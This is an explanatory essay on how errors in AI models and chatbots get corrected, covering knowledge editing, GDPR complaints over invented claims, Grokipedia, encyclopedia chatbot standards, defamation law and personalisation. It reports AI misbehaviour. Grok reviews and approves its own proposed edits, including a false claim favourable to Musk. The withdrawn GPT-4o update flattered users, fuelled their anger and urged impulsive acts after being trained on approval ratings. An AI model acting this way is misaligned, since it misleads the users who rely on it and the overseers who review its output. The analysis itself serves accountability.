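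Changing the documents that the product retrieves works well for telephone numbers, dates and other facts that somebody keeps up to date. It helps only when the product searches, and some models answer most requests without searching. The company also doesn't control most of the web, so if it corrects its own copy of a page, the product may still retrieve the mistake from another site.

A developer can change the model itself by training it further on correct answers or, much more slowly, by removing bad documents and repeating pre-training. If the model invented the claim, there may be no document to remove. The retrained model may also make mistakes that the old one didn't, and anyone who has downloaded the old one can keep using it. A company can withdraw a whole version, as OpenAI did in 2025 with a sycophantic update to GPT-4o, but it is unlikely to do so over a single factual error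 such as a wrong birthday.

### Editing a fact in the weights

Researchers have looked for something between an instruction and retraining. In knowledge editing, they change a small part of a model's weights to replace one fact. A common approach treats a layer of the network as a lookup table. A list of numbers k, the key, represents the subject of a sentence, and multiplying it by the layer's weights W gives a value Wk, from which later layers produce the fact. To make the key k* retrieve a new value v*, the researcher adds

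ΔW = (v* − Wk*) · k*ᵀC⁻¹ / (k*ᵀC⁻¹k*)

to the weights, where C summarises the keys that the layer usually receives. Multiplying ΔW by k* gives v* − Wk*, exactly the change needed. For any other key k, the output moves by the same correction multiplied by

s(k) = k*ᵀC⁻¹k / (k*ᵀC⁻¹k*)

Suppose the edit moves a village's market from Saturday to Tuesday. Ideally, s would be 1 for every other way of referring to the village and 0 for everywhere else. But if a neighbouring hamlet has a similar key and its s is 0.4, it gets 40% of the correction, and the model may start giving Tuesday as the hamlet's market day too. The edit can also change the model's answers to other questions about the village, such as those about its church, because the key mainly represents the village and not the question about it.

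*Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) found that correcting one fact in a model can damage others. The researchers tested 100 single edits to facts about well-known subjects, then asked about other facts that each edit should have left alone. Two families of ordinary models, LLaMA-3 and Qwen2.5, scored between 41% and 65%. Diffusion models, which fill in a text in any order instead of writing from left to right, scored between 51% and 73%. These scores do not support a ranking because they cover only the edits that took hold, which ranged from 18 to 99 depending on the model and method. On a different measure, adding one item to a list, such as a new sibling, did not make any model lose the others.

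Damage can also build up over many edits. *KLOD* (2026) reviews earlier work showing that models may lose earlier corrections as later ones accumulate, and that editing can harm reasoning and question answering in general. The paper links this to small shifts in probability among answers that nobody meant to change. *Beyond the Covariance Trap* (2026) tests a new editing method, which scored 67.3% overall on the small model Llama-3.1-8B in a run of 20 successive edits and 59.2% in a run of 40. On Qwen2.5-7B, it scored 64.9% in a run of 40 and still beat its rivals.

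Forty corrections is very few for a product with millions of users. But the models in these tests are small, and companies may have better private methods. Researchers are also working on the weaknesses. *CLaRE-ty Amid Chaos* (2026) tries to predict which other facts an edit will disturb. *More Edits, More Stable* (2026) studies a technique called lifelong normalization, and its title suggests that models can become more stable with more edits. For now, a company that edits a fact also has to test related facts, and it can't list all of them.

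### Wrong answers already sent

Suppose a poison helpline changes its number, 2,000 people a day ask an assistant for it, and 5% of them get the old one. It takes 30 days for someone to notice and report the error, five for the company to decide that the report is right, and ten to repair it. The number of wrong answers is

2,000 · 0.05 · (30 + 5 + 10) = 4,500

Halving the repair time would prevent 500 of them, while halving the time it takes to notice would prevent 1,500. A company that wants to reduce the harm should therefore put much of its effort into finding errors.

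Correcting a Wikipedia article helps everyone who comes back to it, but the people who received these 4,500 wrong answers may have written the number down and have no reason to ask again. If 40% of them kept no conversation history, the company has no way to send them a correction for 1,800 of the answers.

The repair may also be incomplete. If it works for 90% of the ways people ask, the assistant will still give out ten wrong numbers a day. That adds 3,650 over the following year, nearly as many as it gave out before the repair.

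### The right to an accurate record

People can sue for defamation when an assistant writes falsehoods about them, but European data-protection law gives them another option that doesn't depend on damage to their reputation. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires organisations to keep personal data accurate and to take every reasonable step to erase or correct any errors. The Vienna privacy group noyb has used it against OpenAI twice.

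The first complaint, in April 2024, was that ChatGPT repeatedly gave a wrong date of birth for a public figure instead of indicating that it lacked the information. Schrems confirmed to Fortune (2024) that he was the public figure. According to The Star's *OpenAI's ChatGPT targeted in Austrian privacy complaint* (2024), OpenAI refused to correct or erase the date because correcting data wasn't possible, and did not disclose where the date had come from. heise's *ChatGPT turns man into murderer* adds that OpenAI offered only to block certain prompts. Blocking a public figure's name would suppress a great deal of accurate information along with the one wrong date.

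In the second, far more serious case, Arve Hjalmar Holmen, from Trondheim in Norway, asked ChatGPT who Arve Hjalmar Holmen was. According to Fortune (2025), the answer was that he had murdered two sons, aged 7 and 10, tried to kill a third, and received a 21-year prison sentence. None of this had happened, though parts of the answer resembled his real life. In March 2025, noyb filed a complaint in Norway asking the authority to make OpenAI delete the output and fine-tune the model so that it stops producing such results (noyb, 2025).

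ChatGPT no longer gives that answer because it now searches the web, according to noyb's explanation, as reported by heise. The tendency to invent the story may still be in the weights, and a version without search might bring it back. Fine-tuning might suppress it more thoroughly, but the editing experiments suggest that the company would have to check what else had changed. What the company has to do depends largely on which of the available repairs a regulator considers reasonable.

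No regulator has decided this yet. noyb's *C078 OpenAI OpCo, LLC* gives the history of the birthday complaint. The Austrian authority tried conciliation in May 2024 and concluded in September that the case was not a matter for Austria alone. By January 2025 the complaint was with a unit of the Irish Data Protection Commission, which is responsible because OpenAI has its main European establishment in Ireland. The case was still pending in October 2026, two and a half years after filing. The Holmen complaint also went to Ireland and was still pending in late November.

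The law is also unsettled on whether an invented statement about an identifiable person is personal data at all. In *When AI hallucinates facts about individuals* (October 2026), Jansen suggested that this depends on whether the statement appears fictional or factual. The answer about Holmen seems to qualify, since it gave his full name and presented the crime as fact. It would be strange if regulators decided otherwise, because the right to correction would then cover a wrong birthday copied from a website but not an invented murder.

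### Grokipedia, where a model rules on corrections

Elon Musk's company xAI launched Grokipedia in October 2025 as a rival to Wikipedia. xAI's model Grok writes the articles, copying or rewriting many from Wikipedia. The articles are fixed texts that everyone can read, so they are easier to correct than an assistant's answers. Readers can propose changes and cite evidence, but Grok accepts or rejects the changes. *Wikipedia and Grokipedia* (Hadad, Loru and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this central reviewer with Wikipedia, where contributors edit the text directly and undo one another's edits.

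The journalist Charlie Savage found that a Grokipedia entry about him described episodes that never happened and cited articles that didn't exist. In *Fixing Grokipedia's Fake News*, Savage (2026) recounts how a volunteer asked Grok to read Savage's blog post about the errors and correct them. Grok rejected the request as too vague and the post as a self-published source from an interested party. Savage thought this was reasonable as a general policy, but no independent source reports that an invented event didn't happen.

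The volunteer tried again with a single claim. According to the entry, a critic had accused Savage on 4 August 2020 of quoting selectively from a plea agreement in a 30 July article, but a Justice Department press release showed that the agreement dated from later in August. Grok deleted the claim, this time treating the same blog post as reliable supporting evidence. Savage eventually got it to fix or remove most of the other made-up claims.

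Wikipedia avoids this problem by placing the burden of proof on whoever wants to keep a claim. If nobody can find the article that a sentence cites, an editor can delete the sentence without proving that the event it describes never happened. Companies should follow the same rule for complaints about their assistants, so that Holmen would not have to prove that there was no murder.

Grok has also increasingly reviewed its own proposals. CJR's *Grok Is Now Editing Itself* (2026), an analysis by the Tow Center at Columbia University, found that Grok had come to make more than three quarters of the suggestions. It accepted about two thirds of its own and 70% of those from people. The rejections suggest some restraint, but a model that gets a fact wrong when it proposes a change may make the same mistake when it reviews the change. One day after the release of new files on the sex offender Jeffrey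 Epstein, Grok proposed adding to Musk's entry that the files had never mentioned him, although the new batch mentioned him several times.

Grokipedia took a median of about three minutes to decide on a suggested edit, and it approved 76.5% of factual updates. But on 24 April 2026 it stopped reviewing edits. DiResta and Robertson (2026) examined 34,519 pages with 225,496 suggested edits and found no decision in the three months that followed, as they report in *Grokipedia Stopped Reviewing Edits in April. It Didn’t Tell Anyone*. Readers kept sending corrections, and 13,002 were waiting by August. The article on SpaceX, another of Musk's companies, did not even mention the company's stock-market launch.

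Grokipedia's edit log had also become unreliable. A mass rewrite in March seems to have broken the links between old suggestions and the passages they referred to, and the log now listed many accepted edits as rejected. In the entry on the actress Prunella Scales, nine of ten accepted edits were listed as rejected, although the article seemed to include them. Other AI systems cite Grokipedia, so an outdated entry can lead them to give wrong answers. An analysis from March counted about 356,000 such citations, compared with roughly 25 million for Wikipedia.

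Updates to Grokipedia resumed in late September, according to *Elon Musk's Grokipedia is littered with mistakes* (Adair, 2026). Bill Adair, who founded the fact-checking site PolitiFact, found 32 errors in his 5,600-word Grokipedia biography, which was labelled "fact-checked by Grok". Seven of the errors were inventions. Another article confused him with a baseball player of the same name. His Wikipedia biography had 700 words and no errors, but it dwelt on trivial events and contained no criticism of his work. Adair thinks Wikipedia's editors could use AI to find what their articles lack, which seems a better use of a model than letting it make the final decision on corrections.

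### What companies could adopt

A public error log would be a good start. Outsiders already log some errors. For example, the OECD's *ChatGPT Generates Defamatory Falsehoods Leading to GDPR Violations* (2025) is an entry on the Holmen case in a public incident monitor. But such a monitor is unlikely to include a minor error like a wrong birthday. A company's own log could give the false claim, the correct one with a source, the dates of the report and the repair, the versions affected, and the kind of repair. It should leave out the names of private people, because an entry naming Holmen would spread the accusation further. An outside body should keep a copy in case the company changes the log, as happened at Grokipedia.

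The log could also provide test questions for each new version of the model. If an error survives in a share f of the ways people might ask, the chance of catching it with n randomly chosen wordings is

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

If f, the chance that a wording produces the error, is 5%, a test with 20 wordings will catch the error 64% of the time, and one with about 60 will catch it 95% of the time. Testing every logged error this way is tedious, but a computer can do most of it. Without such tests, a company might announce a correction and then release a new model that repeats the error.

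Wikipedia's version history is harder to adapt to language models. It shows exactly which words changed, but a new model changes the answers to more questions than anyone could list. Change notes for an assistant could still cover the company's deliberate changes, such as new system instructions or blocked subjects, and report whether errors in the log have returned.

A named contact requires no new technology. Mitchum wrote to a dictionary and got a reply from an editor who could have the entry revised. A person who complains about an assistant should likewise get a decision, with reasons, by a fixed date from someone who can order a repair. They should also be able to ask someone else to review that decision. A model could sort the complaints and look for evidence, but a person should check any complaint it rejects, particularly if the same model made the original mistake.

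Notifying affected users is harder, because a company can only notify people if it knows what it told them. In the helpline example, 60% of the 4,500 recipients had a saved conversation, so a notice could reach 2,700 of them. Keeping more records would raise that number but reduce confidentiality. To avoid this, the app could download a list of serious corrections and compare it with conversations stored on the user's own device, so that the company doesn't have to read them. Users should be notified of an error as serious as a wrong poison helpline number, but not of a mistake about Mendeleev's birth order, because people will ignore notices if they get too many.

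## Who writes the standard and who answers for the output

German newspapers have to print the name of an editor who is legally responsible for their contents, so anyone with a complaint knows whom to address. Most edited publications work similarly. A named body, such as a publisher or an editorial board, adopts a standard, its staff apply it to each text before publication, and the publisher answers for what it publishes. The editor can't put all the blame on the writer, because the editor could have stopped the text.

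This kind of review is practical because many people read the same text. If an editor spends an hour on an article with 10,000 readers, that is about a third of a second per reader. An assistant writes a new answer for one reader, who would have to wait while an editor checked it. If an encyclopedia's chatbot gave 100,000 answers a day and an editor could check one every five minutes, checking them all would take more than 1,000 editors working eight hours a day.

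If the ten editors checked a random sample instead, they could still miss errors. Even if all 960 answers in the sample passed, the share of bad answers overall could plausibly be as high as 3/960, or about 0.3%. That is about 300 bad answers a day, and readers would already have them. So the editors need a way to apply their standard before the answers are written.

### Editors write rules for a chatbot

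*Editorial Alignment* (Enni, Bilstrup and colleagues, 2026) describes an attempt to have editors set the standard for a chatbot that a Nordic online encyclopedia was building. In editorial alignment, editors write down what the chatbot's text should be like, engineers build as much of that as they can into the system, and both keep revising the document. The team had already decided that the chatbot would answer only from the encyclopedia's articles, decline questions outside its scope, and favor the most relevant material over complete coverage.

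The first workshop, in late 2025, brought together four senior editors who also trained new colleagues. They worried most about the articles themselves, some of which were out of date or contradicted one another. An old article does little harm if people have to search for it, but a chatbot might show it to anyone. The editors also found the prototype's tone too academic for the young people who make up much of the site's audience. They had a good idea of what would suit these readers, but couldn't write it as instructions a system could follow without an editor checking every answer.

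An experienced editor may see at once that a sentence is wrong for the publication without being able to name the rule it breaks. Asked for the rules in the abstract, professionals tend to recite official policy or rationalise their habits. The researchers therefore based the second workshop, in spring 2026, on actual editing. Four senior editors took part, including three from the first workshop. Beforehand, each picked three of 20 real questions and answers from the public prototype and edited them as they would any other text. At the workshop they explained their changes, and the group compiled a list of values, good practices and limits. They let contradictions stand at first, then resolved them or decided which entry took priority.

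Most of these early complaints were about content. One answer about a dialect didn't explain its central terms. Another, about a form of neurodivergence, contained nothing false but left out context that readers needed to avoid forming a prejudice. Someone who asked about train departures had to read about the geography and history of the stations before learning that the chatbot couldn't help.

The researchers then showed the editors four answers designed to provoke them, written by Claude Sonnet 4.6 as a plain-language assistant, a popular-science storyteller, a friend of middle-school pupils, and a social-media personality with emojis. The editors had to justify any change to these answers with something on their list, or amend the list if nothing on it supported the change. They thought the answers contained the right information, but disliked anything chatty, patronising or figurative.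 One said that a writer who tries to get inside the reader's head is "on rather shaky ground". Tone had come up in both earlier discussions, but nobody had managed to state these limits.

The finished standard has five values: respect the reader's time and attention, give appropriate context, present the content so that people can learn from it, don't talk down to the reader, and keep a neutral, measured tone. It also has twelve rules for putting these values into practice.

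| Purpose | Rules |
| --- | --- |
| Structure | Open with a paragraph that summarises the answer; indicate how the chatbot has understood the question; keep fine detail for the body |
| Explanation | Define essential concepts; avoid jargon and complex or academic prose; give the time and place of historical facts; illustrate key concepts with examples, but only ones from the source articles |
| Tone | No emotional or normative judgements; no direct address; no assumptions about the reader; no figurative or narrative language |
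| Formal details | Follow the encyclopedia's existing style guide |

Suppose somebody asks why fertiliser kills fish. A chatty assistant might answer:

Algae that turn water green can consume all the nutrients and then use up the oxygen, which harms the fish.

An answer that follows the rules might begin:

Fertiliser can kill the fish in a lake by making algae multiply. When the algae die, bacteria break them down and use up oxygen that the fish need.

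The first version addresses the reader and includes a guess about what they have seen, a metaphor and an expression of pity. The encyclopedia's developers moved the chatbot from this conversational style to impersonal, third-person text, mainly by changing what they give the model with each question and restricting the form of its output.

Enni and colleagues had not expected the standard to be so close to the rules for ordinary encyclopedia articles. They take this as a sign that the workshop uncovered what the editors really value. The similarity may also result from the method, since editors who work as usual will tend to produce their usual kind of text. Management cared at least as much about reaching young and less educated readers, and was more willing to relax the style. Testing both versions on such readers would help settle the disagreement, but the study did not do this. It also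 did not measure how often the chatbot follows the rules. Even if a chatbot follows each of the twelve rules 98% of the time, it will follow all twelve in only about 78% of its answers (0.98¹²), assuming breaches are independent.

The evidence comes from five editors at one encyclopedia, so other institutions can adopt the procedure more safely than the rules. A tabloid's editors, for example, would probably want different rules.

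Enni and colleagues set out to avoid the usual practice of collecting people's preferences and leaving developers to decide what to do with them. The editors did argue over principles and write a document that changed the product. But the researchers themselves make the most serious criticism, which is that management owns the project and can override the standard or quietly neglect it without asking the editors. They would make the editors formal co-owners, require an editorial process for any departure from the standard, and hold regular workshops to review the chatbot's answers. They also concede that readers had no part in the process.

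### What encyclopedias allow models to write

The editors of the English Wikipedia do have power over their standard, and they tightened it in March 2026. A guideline from November 2025, quoted in Willison (2025), prohibited only generating new articles "from scratch" with language models. On 20 March, according to 404 Media's *Wikipedia Bans AI-Generated Content*, the editors accepted a much stricter version. Wikipedia's guideline on writing articles with large language models now prohibits using a model to generate or rewrite article content, because such text often violates the site's core content policies. Editors may still ask a model to suggest improvements to their own writing, provided they review the suggestions and the model adds no content of its own. They may also use one to translate articles from other language editions, under separate rules.

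The vote was 44 to 2 in favor according to Enni and colleagues, and 40 to 2 according to Information Age. The rule is a guideline, so it allows occasional exceptions. It also protects people who happen to write like a model, since style alone isn't enough evidence for a sanction.

Ilyas Lebleu, who proposed the rule, was worried about volume as well as quality. In early March, a suspected bot called TomWikiAssist wrote several articles and edited others. Lebleu said that an AI agent "can just run wild 24 hours per day" (Adair 2026, *Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content*). Wikipedia's essay on large language models describes an informal social contract in which editors put real effort into their contributions so that others needn't clean up after them. With a model, people can contribute text without that effort. If generating a draft takes one minute and checking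 it against its sources takes a volunteer 30, an hour of generating makes 30 hours of work for other people.

This argument would hold even if models wrote as well and as accurately as people, as long as volunteers have to check the text and checking takes longer than generating. It would weaken if reliable software could do most of the checking, or if models made so few mistakes that a light review was enough. For now, Wikipedia has instead built tools to find model-generated text. Since September 2026, its editing software has warned people who paste in text with traces of a major chatbot. The German-language edition has adopted a more comprehensive ban, which almost two thirds of participants supported, according to heise online's *Wikipedia bans AI-generated articles, AI may only assist*.

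These rules apply to what goes into an encyclopedia. A chatbot that rewrites the articles for each reader can distort them without changing the originals, and few encyclopedias have published rules for that. Sweden's Nationalencyklopedin offers an assistant called AI-Martin, and Britannica has a chatbot too. When Enni and colleagues looked, neither had published an editorial standard for its chatbot's answers, though the Swedish encyclopedia was understood to be working on an AI policy. Denmark's Lex bans the publication of AI-generated content and allows models in its internal work only if people review the results. Aarhus University has announced that it is working with Lex on a chatbot that answers from Lex's articles and shows its sources.

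Wikipedia's volunteers have resisted this kind of rewriting as well. In June 2025 the Wikimedia Foundation began testing model-written summaries of Wikipedia articles. Editors reacted furiously, one called the plan a "ghastly idea", and the Foundation halted the rollout the same month. The Foundation depends on its volunteers, which gave them leverage that the editors in the Nordic study lacked.

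The Norwegian encyclopedia Store norske leksikon went further than most in applying its own principles to a chatbot. It bans model-written articles because models predict likely words and don't check them against primary sources. It also experimented with a chatbot but decided not to launch it. Enni and colleagues, relying on a 2023 news report, explain that the models made up too much for the encyclopedia to take responsibility for the answers. Those models are long out of date, so the decision is poor evidence about current ones. But the reasoning was sensible, and a company could also ask before a launch whether it would take responsibility for a chatbot's answers as it would for an article.

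### The companies' standards

OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution are editorial standards too, in the sense that each describes what an institution's text should be like. They also cover many questions that an encyclopedia doesn't face, such as whose instructions the model should follow. The companies wrote them in different ways.

| | OpenAI's Model Spec | Anthropic's constitution |
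| --- | --- | --- |
| Writers | Dozens of employees have contributed text | A small group, with the philosopher Amanda Askell as main author |
| Amendments | Any employee can propose one; people from across the company approve the final version | Anthropic decides |
| Outside input | Feedback forms, published criticism and surveys of the public | Comments from outside experts, and from earlier Claude models |
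| Checks | Test scenarios for as many rules as possible, and more detailed tests of particular subjects | The company's own tests, with results published alongside new models |

Anthropic's use of comments from Claude models is unusual. A newspaper would naturally consult the reporters who have to follow its style guide, but whether a model's comments are comparable to a reporter's depends on whether models have views at all, which is disputed. On the cultural-technology view, Anthropic is testing how its product responds to a text, which is still useful if the response reveals an ambiguous passage.

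OpenAI argues that even a capable model needs a detailed standard, because intelligence doesn't determine which trade-offs to make between values. If the model were told only to be helpful and safe, it would in effect decide what to refuse, and people would have nothing specific to debate. A published rule also lets users tell whether odd behaviour is a mistake or a policy.

OpenAI wants its rules to be specific enough that one person can write an answer and another can recognise whether it complies. The Nordic editors' ban on direct address meets that test well, since a computer could find most breaches by searching for the word "you". "Respect the reader's time and attention" is much weaker, because two careful editors could disagree about whether almost any answer complies. Anthropic's constitution relies more on explanation and judgement, which should help in unforeseen situations but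 makes a breach harder for an outsider to prove.

Unlike a printed style guide, which applies to the next issue, the Model Spec usually describes behaviour that OpenAI hopes to reach within about three months, so a released model may not match it yet. OpenAI explains that training may lag behind a new rule, accidentally teach the opposite, or miss rare situations, and that a model may give the right answers in training for the wrong reasons. When the company finds a conflict between the document and a model, it may change either one. Changing the document is reasonable if the rule was bad, but it also lets OpenAI repeal a rule that its own model broke, and only people who compare the published versions are likely to notice.

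Both companies have asked the public what the rules should be. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, had about 1,000 Americans propose and vote on principles, then trained an experimental model on the result. In 2025 OpenAI asked more than 1,000 people in various countries to judge possible answers, compared their judgements with the Model Spec, and made some changes to it. In each case the company chose the questions and decided what to do with the answers, so the public, much like the Nordic editors, could influence the rules but had no power to set them.

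The people who rate answers can have more say than these consultations suggest. Enni and colleagues quote a 2022 Anthropic paper on training models mainly for helpfulness and harmlessness. Its researchers mostly "let our crowdworkers interpret these concepts as they see fit". Anthropic's methods have changed a great deal since then, but the public still seldom sees the instructions that companies give to raters, or to the models that replace them.

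### Publishers, distributors and platforms

A specification gives no rights to a person whom an assistant falsely calls a criminal. That person may have a data-protection complaint, as Arve Hjalmar Holmen does in Norway, or may sue for defamation. In the United States, a defamation claimant generally has to show that the publisher communicated a false statement of fact to someone else, that it damaged the claimant's reputation, and that the publisher was to some degree at fault. Private people generally have to show at least carelessness, while public figures have to show "actual malice", meaning that the publisher knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was true.

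American law traditionally treated publishers and distributors differently. A newspaper that prints a reader's libelous letter can be liable as if it had written the letter, because it chose to print it. A bookshop or library is liable only if it knew, or had reason to know, that a work was defamatory. In 1991 a federal court treated the online service CompuServe as a distributor because it did not review what others posted there. Four years later a New York court treated Prodigy, a competitor, as a publisher because it moderated its message boards, which meant that a company took on more legal risk by enforcing an editorial standard than by having none.

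Congress changed this in 1996 with Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act. An online service can now moderate what its users post without being liable as the publisher, and courts have generally rejected claims that treat services as distributors too. The protection covers information somebody else provides, but not content the service itself helped create or develop.

When a language model invents a claim that an innocent person is an embezzler, the company behind it will find it hard to describe that claim as information from someone else. The cultural-technology view traces a model's output to millions of human writers, but none of them made the invented claim. A company has a better argument when its assistant accurately quotes a defamatory web page. The hardest cases will be summaries that are partly faithful and partly invented.

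### Defamation suits in the United States

The first major ruling came in *Walters v. OpenAI*. In 2023 the journalist Frederick Riehl asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit brought by a gun-rights group. The summary falsely described the radio host Mark Walters as a defendant accused of embezzling from the group. Riehl soon found that this was untrue and did not publish it. Walters sued, and in May 2025 a Georgia court ruled for OpenAI without a trial.

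The court gave three reasons, each sufficient by itself. First, a reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken the summary as fact. ChatGPT had told him it couldn't open the link he gave it, and OpenAI warned users about errors. Second, Walters had shown neither that OpenAI was careless nor that it acted with actual malice, which he had to prove as a public figure. Third, he had suffered no actual harm and was not entitled to damages on any other basis.

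The first reason is the most troubling for anyone who wants assistants to meet an editor's standard. A newspaper could hardly excuse a libel with a notice that some of its stories might be false. If general warnings protected a company in every case, it could promote its assistant as a source of knowledge and then argue in court that nobody should believe it. However, the ruling depended heavily on the fact that Riehl knew the subject, had access to the real complaint and doubted what he read, unlike an employer who looks up a job applicant and believes the answer.

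The question of fault is likely to matter more in later cases. American courts sometimes assess carelessness by asking whether a precaution would have cost less than the harm it could be expected to prevent:

C < s · p · L

Leaving out a precaution is careless when its cost, C, is less than s × p × L, where s is the share of harmful cases it would stop, p is the chance of harm without it, and L is the size of the harm. Suppose one answer in ten million about a named person does $50,000 of damage, and an automatic check would catch half of these for a tenth of a cent per answer. The check would save an expected quarter of a cent per answer, so leaving it out would be careless. These numbers are invented, but a claimant could ask a company for real ones. A complaint also changes the case, because a company usually doesn't know beforehand that its assistant is defaming a particular person, but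 it can't claim ignorance afterwards.

Two other lawsuits have produced no ruling on who answers for a model's output. Jeffery Battle, an aerospace educator, sued Microsoft because Bing had mixed up his biography with that of a convicted terrorist with a similar name. In October 2024 a federal court in Maryland sent the dispute to private arbitration. The activist Robby Starbuck sued Meta because its AI assistant linked him to the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021. They settled in August 2025, and Starbuck agreed to advise Meta on political bias in its AI.

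Two suits against Google raise the question more directly. Wolf River Electric, a solar company in Minnesota, sued in 2025 over an AI summary in Google's search results that falsely said the state's attorney general was suing the company. Wolf River says customers cancelled contracts because of the summary. If it can prove that, it will have readers who believed the statement and a measurable loss, both of which Walters lacked. Starbuck sued Google in October 2025 over false accusations of serious crimes. Neither case had reached trial by the end of 2025.

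### German courts

Under German law, someone who asks a court to forbid the repetition of a false statement doesn't have to prove that the publisher was at fault, though a claim for damages generally does require fault. A company answers directly for statements it makes or adopts as its own, but it usually has to act on other people's content on its platform only after someone points out a violation.

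An early case about automated text fell between these two positions. Google's search box had suggested "Scientology" and "fraud" after a businessman's name. In 2013 Germany's Federal Court of Justice ruled that the suggestions were Google's own content because its software produced them, even though they reflected other people's searches. The court did not expect Google to check every suggestion in advance, but held it responsible once it learned of a violation and failed to keep it from recurring.

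Later courts have been stricter. In February 2024 a regional court in Kiel ruled on a case about a business-information website that had wrongly reported a company faced deletion from the commercial register for lack of assets. Software had matched an official notice to the wrong company, and the operator argued that the process was fully automatic. The court held the operator directly responsible because it had chosen to publish automatically. The software was not a language model, but the court's reasoning fits language models well.

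In September 2025, the regional court in Hamburg issued a preliminary injunction that forbade xAI to repeat a false claim about the campaign group Campact. The claim, that Campact received taxpayers' money, had appeared in a post on the social network X from the account of Grok, xAI's assistant. The court treated the post as a factual statement for which xAI was responsible, although a model had written it. The order doesn't bind other judges because it is preliminary and comes from a lower court. It also concerned a public post, which is closer to ordinary publishing than a private answer to one user is.

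Because a model can repeat a deleted claim in different words, a strict rule would give companies a strong reason to find better fixes. It might also lead them to block whole subjects or refuse to discuss named people, including politicians the public needs to know about. Making companies liable only after a complaint avoids some of this, but leaves the first victims with little protection.

The same reasoning could apply to institutions that put their own name on somebody else's model. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a customer whom its website's chatbot had misinformed about bereavement fares. The tribunal rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. An encyclopedia that launches a chatbot under its own name should expect to answer for the chatbot's output, even if it had no part in training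 the model and can't inspect the weights. Store norske leksikon was unwilling to take on that responsibility in 2023.

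## What changes when answers are tailored to one reader in conversation

An assistant's answer usually has one reader, and the next person to ask may get a different answer. Some of the difference comes from random word choice, but assistants also adapt to the person asking. With an encyclopedia article, neighbours who disagree about it know they have read the same words, and when somebody complains, the editor, the lawyers and any curious outsider can read the same page.

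### The loss of the shared page

Many assistants have a memory that stores details about a user and gives them to the model in later conversations. Follow-up questions change the answers further, because the model responds to everything said so far, including the user's objections. It may also match the user's tone.

Under OpenAI's October 2025 Model Spec, context, including a user's history, can override the weakest rules. In its own products, OpenAI doesn't let personalisation override any stronger rule, such as the one on objectivity. This limit is sensible, but users who see only their own answers can't tell whether the company keeps to it. They also may not know what shaped an answer, since they usually can't see a developer's instructions, and ChatGPT may drop older messages from a very long conversation without their noticing.

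Suppose an assistant remembers ten yes-or-no facts about each user, and all of them affect its answers. Each question then has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 versions of its answer. If 10,000 people ask the same question and the versions are equally common, about ten people see each one. If one reader in 1,000 checks a given footnote, as in the earlier example, someone will almost certainly check it in an article that all 10,000 people read, but the chance is about 1% when it appears in just one of these versions.

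Due weight suffers in a way that is harder to notice. In the earlier example of the lake, an answer of 300 words should give 225 to fertiliser, 60 to warmer water and 15 to dumping. Imagine an assistant that has learned to please both farmers and people who dislike farming:

| Explanation | Answer to a farmer | Answer to a critic of farming | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fertiliser | 180 words | 270 words | 225 words |
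| Warmer water | 110 words | 10 words | 60 words |
| Dumping | 10 words | 20 words | 15 words |

The average of the two answers is perfect, but an editor would have to move 50 words in either one to correct it. On Wikipedia, the farmer and the critic would argue on the article's talk page. With the assistant, each gets an answer that seems reasonable, and neither knows about the other's. The same could happen with vocabulary if the assistant wrote "death tax" to opponents of the tax and "estate tax" to its supporters.

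### How approval turns into flattery

An assistant can learn to please people without anyone intending it. Developers usually combine several scores in post-training. Suppose r₁ measures the quality of an answer, r₂ measures how well users like it, and w is the weight on users' approval:

r = (1 − w) · r₁ + w · r₂

Suppose a novelist asks an assistant about a draft whose plot makes no sense. A candid answer scores one point higher than a flattering one on quality, but two points lower on approval. If training gives approval a weight of w and quality a weight of 1 − w, the candid answer's overall advantage is (1 − w) − 2w = 1 − 3w. Training therefore favours flattery once w exceeds a third, even if nobody decided that the assistant should flatter novelists. If the two answers start out equally likely and β, which limits how far training can move the model, is 0.25, the candid answer has a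 probability of 94% after training at w = 0.1 and 12% at w = 0.5.

This seems to be roughly what went wrong with the GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in 2025. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. Together with other changes, this weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Memory made the sycophancy worse in some cases, though OpenAI had no evidence that it did so generally.

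OpenAI's tests had not caught this. Its automated evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. Some expert testers, whose job was the closest to an editor's, thought the model felt slightly off. But OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy, and it overruled the testers and released the update because users were pleased. It later called this the wrong decision.

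OpenAI began the release on Thursday 24 April, when ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users. By Sunday the company could see something was wrong and changed the system instructions. On Monday it began restoring the old version, which took about a day. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Fortune (2025) that the company had released a model with clearly different goals from the ones it wanted. Someone who doubts that models have goals can make the same complaint, because the model violated OpenAI's published standard against sycophancy.

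OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy and to let behaviour problems block a release. It also promised more personalisation, including a choice of default personalities, in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement on the affair. That would help people who find the assistant's manner irritating, but it's a doubtful remedy for flattery, because many people would choose to be flattered.

### What flattery does to people

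Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, tested 11 models on requests for personal advice and on descriptions of bad behaviour. The models endorsed what the user had done or planned 49% more often than people did. On 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where the community had judged the writer to be in the wrong, the models sided with the writer 51% of the time. The Decoder quotes an example in which someone had hung their rubbish on a tree in a park without bins. The most popular human reply explained that visitors were supposed to take their rubbish home. GPT-4o praised the person's intention to clean up and blamed the park.

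Three experiments then measured the effect on people. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in a conflict and read a reply that either endorsed or disapproved of their behaviour. In the third, participants discussed a conflict from their own lives with a model for eight turns.

| Experiment | Participants | Belief that they were right | Willingness to repair the relationship |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
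| Imagined conflict, warm or neutral tone | 804 | 62% higher | 28% lower |
| Imagined conflict, reply labelled human or AI | 801 | 43% higher | 21% lower |
| Real conflict, live conversation | 800 | 25% higher | 10% lower |

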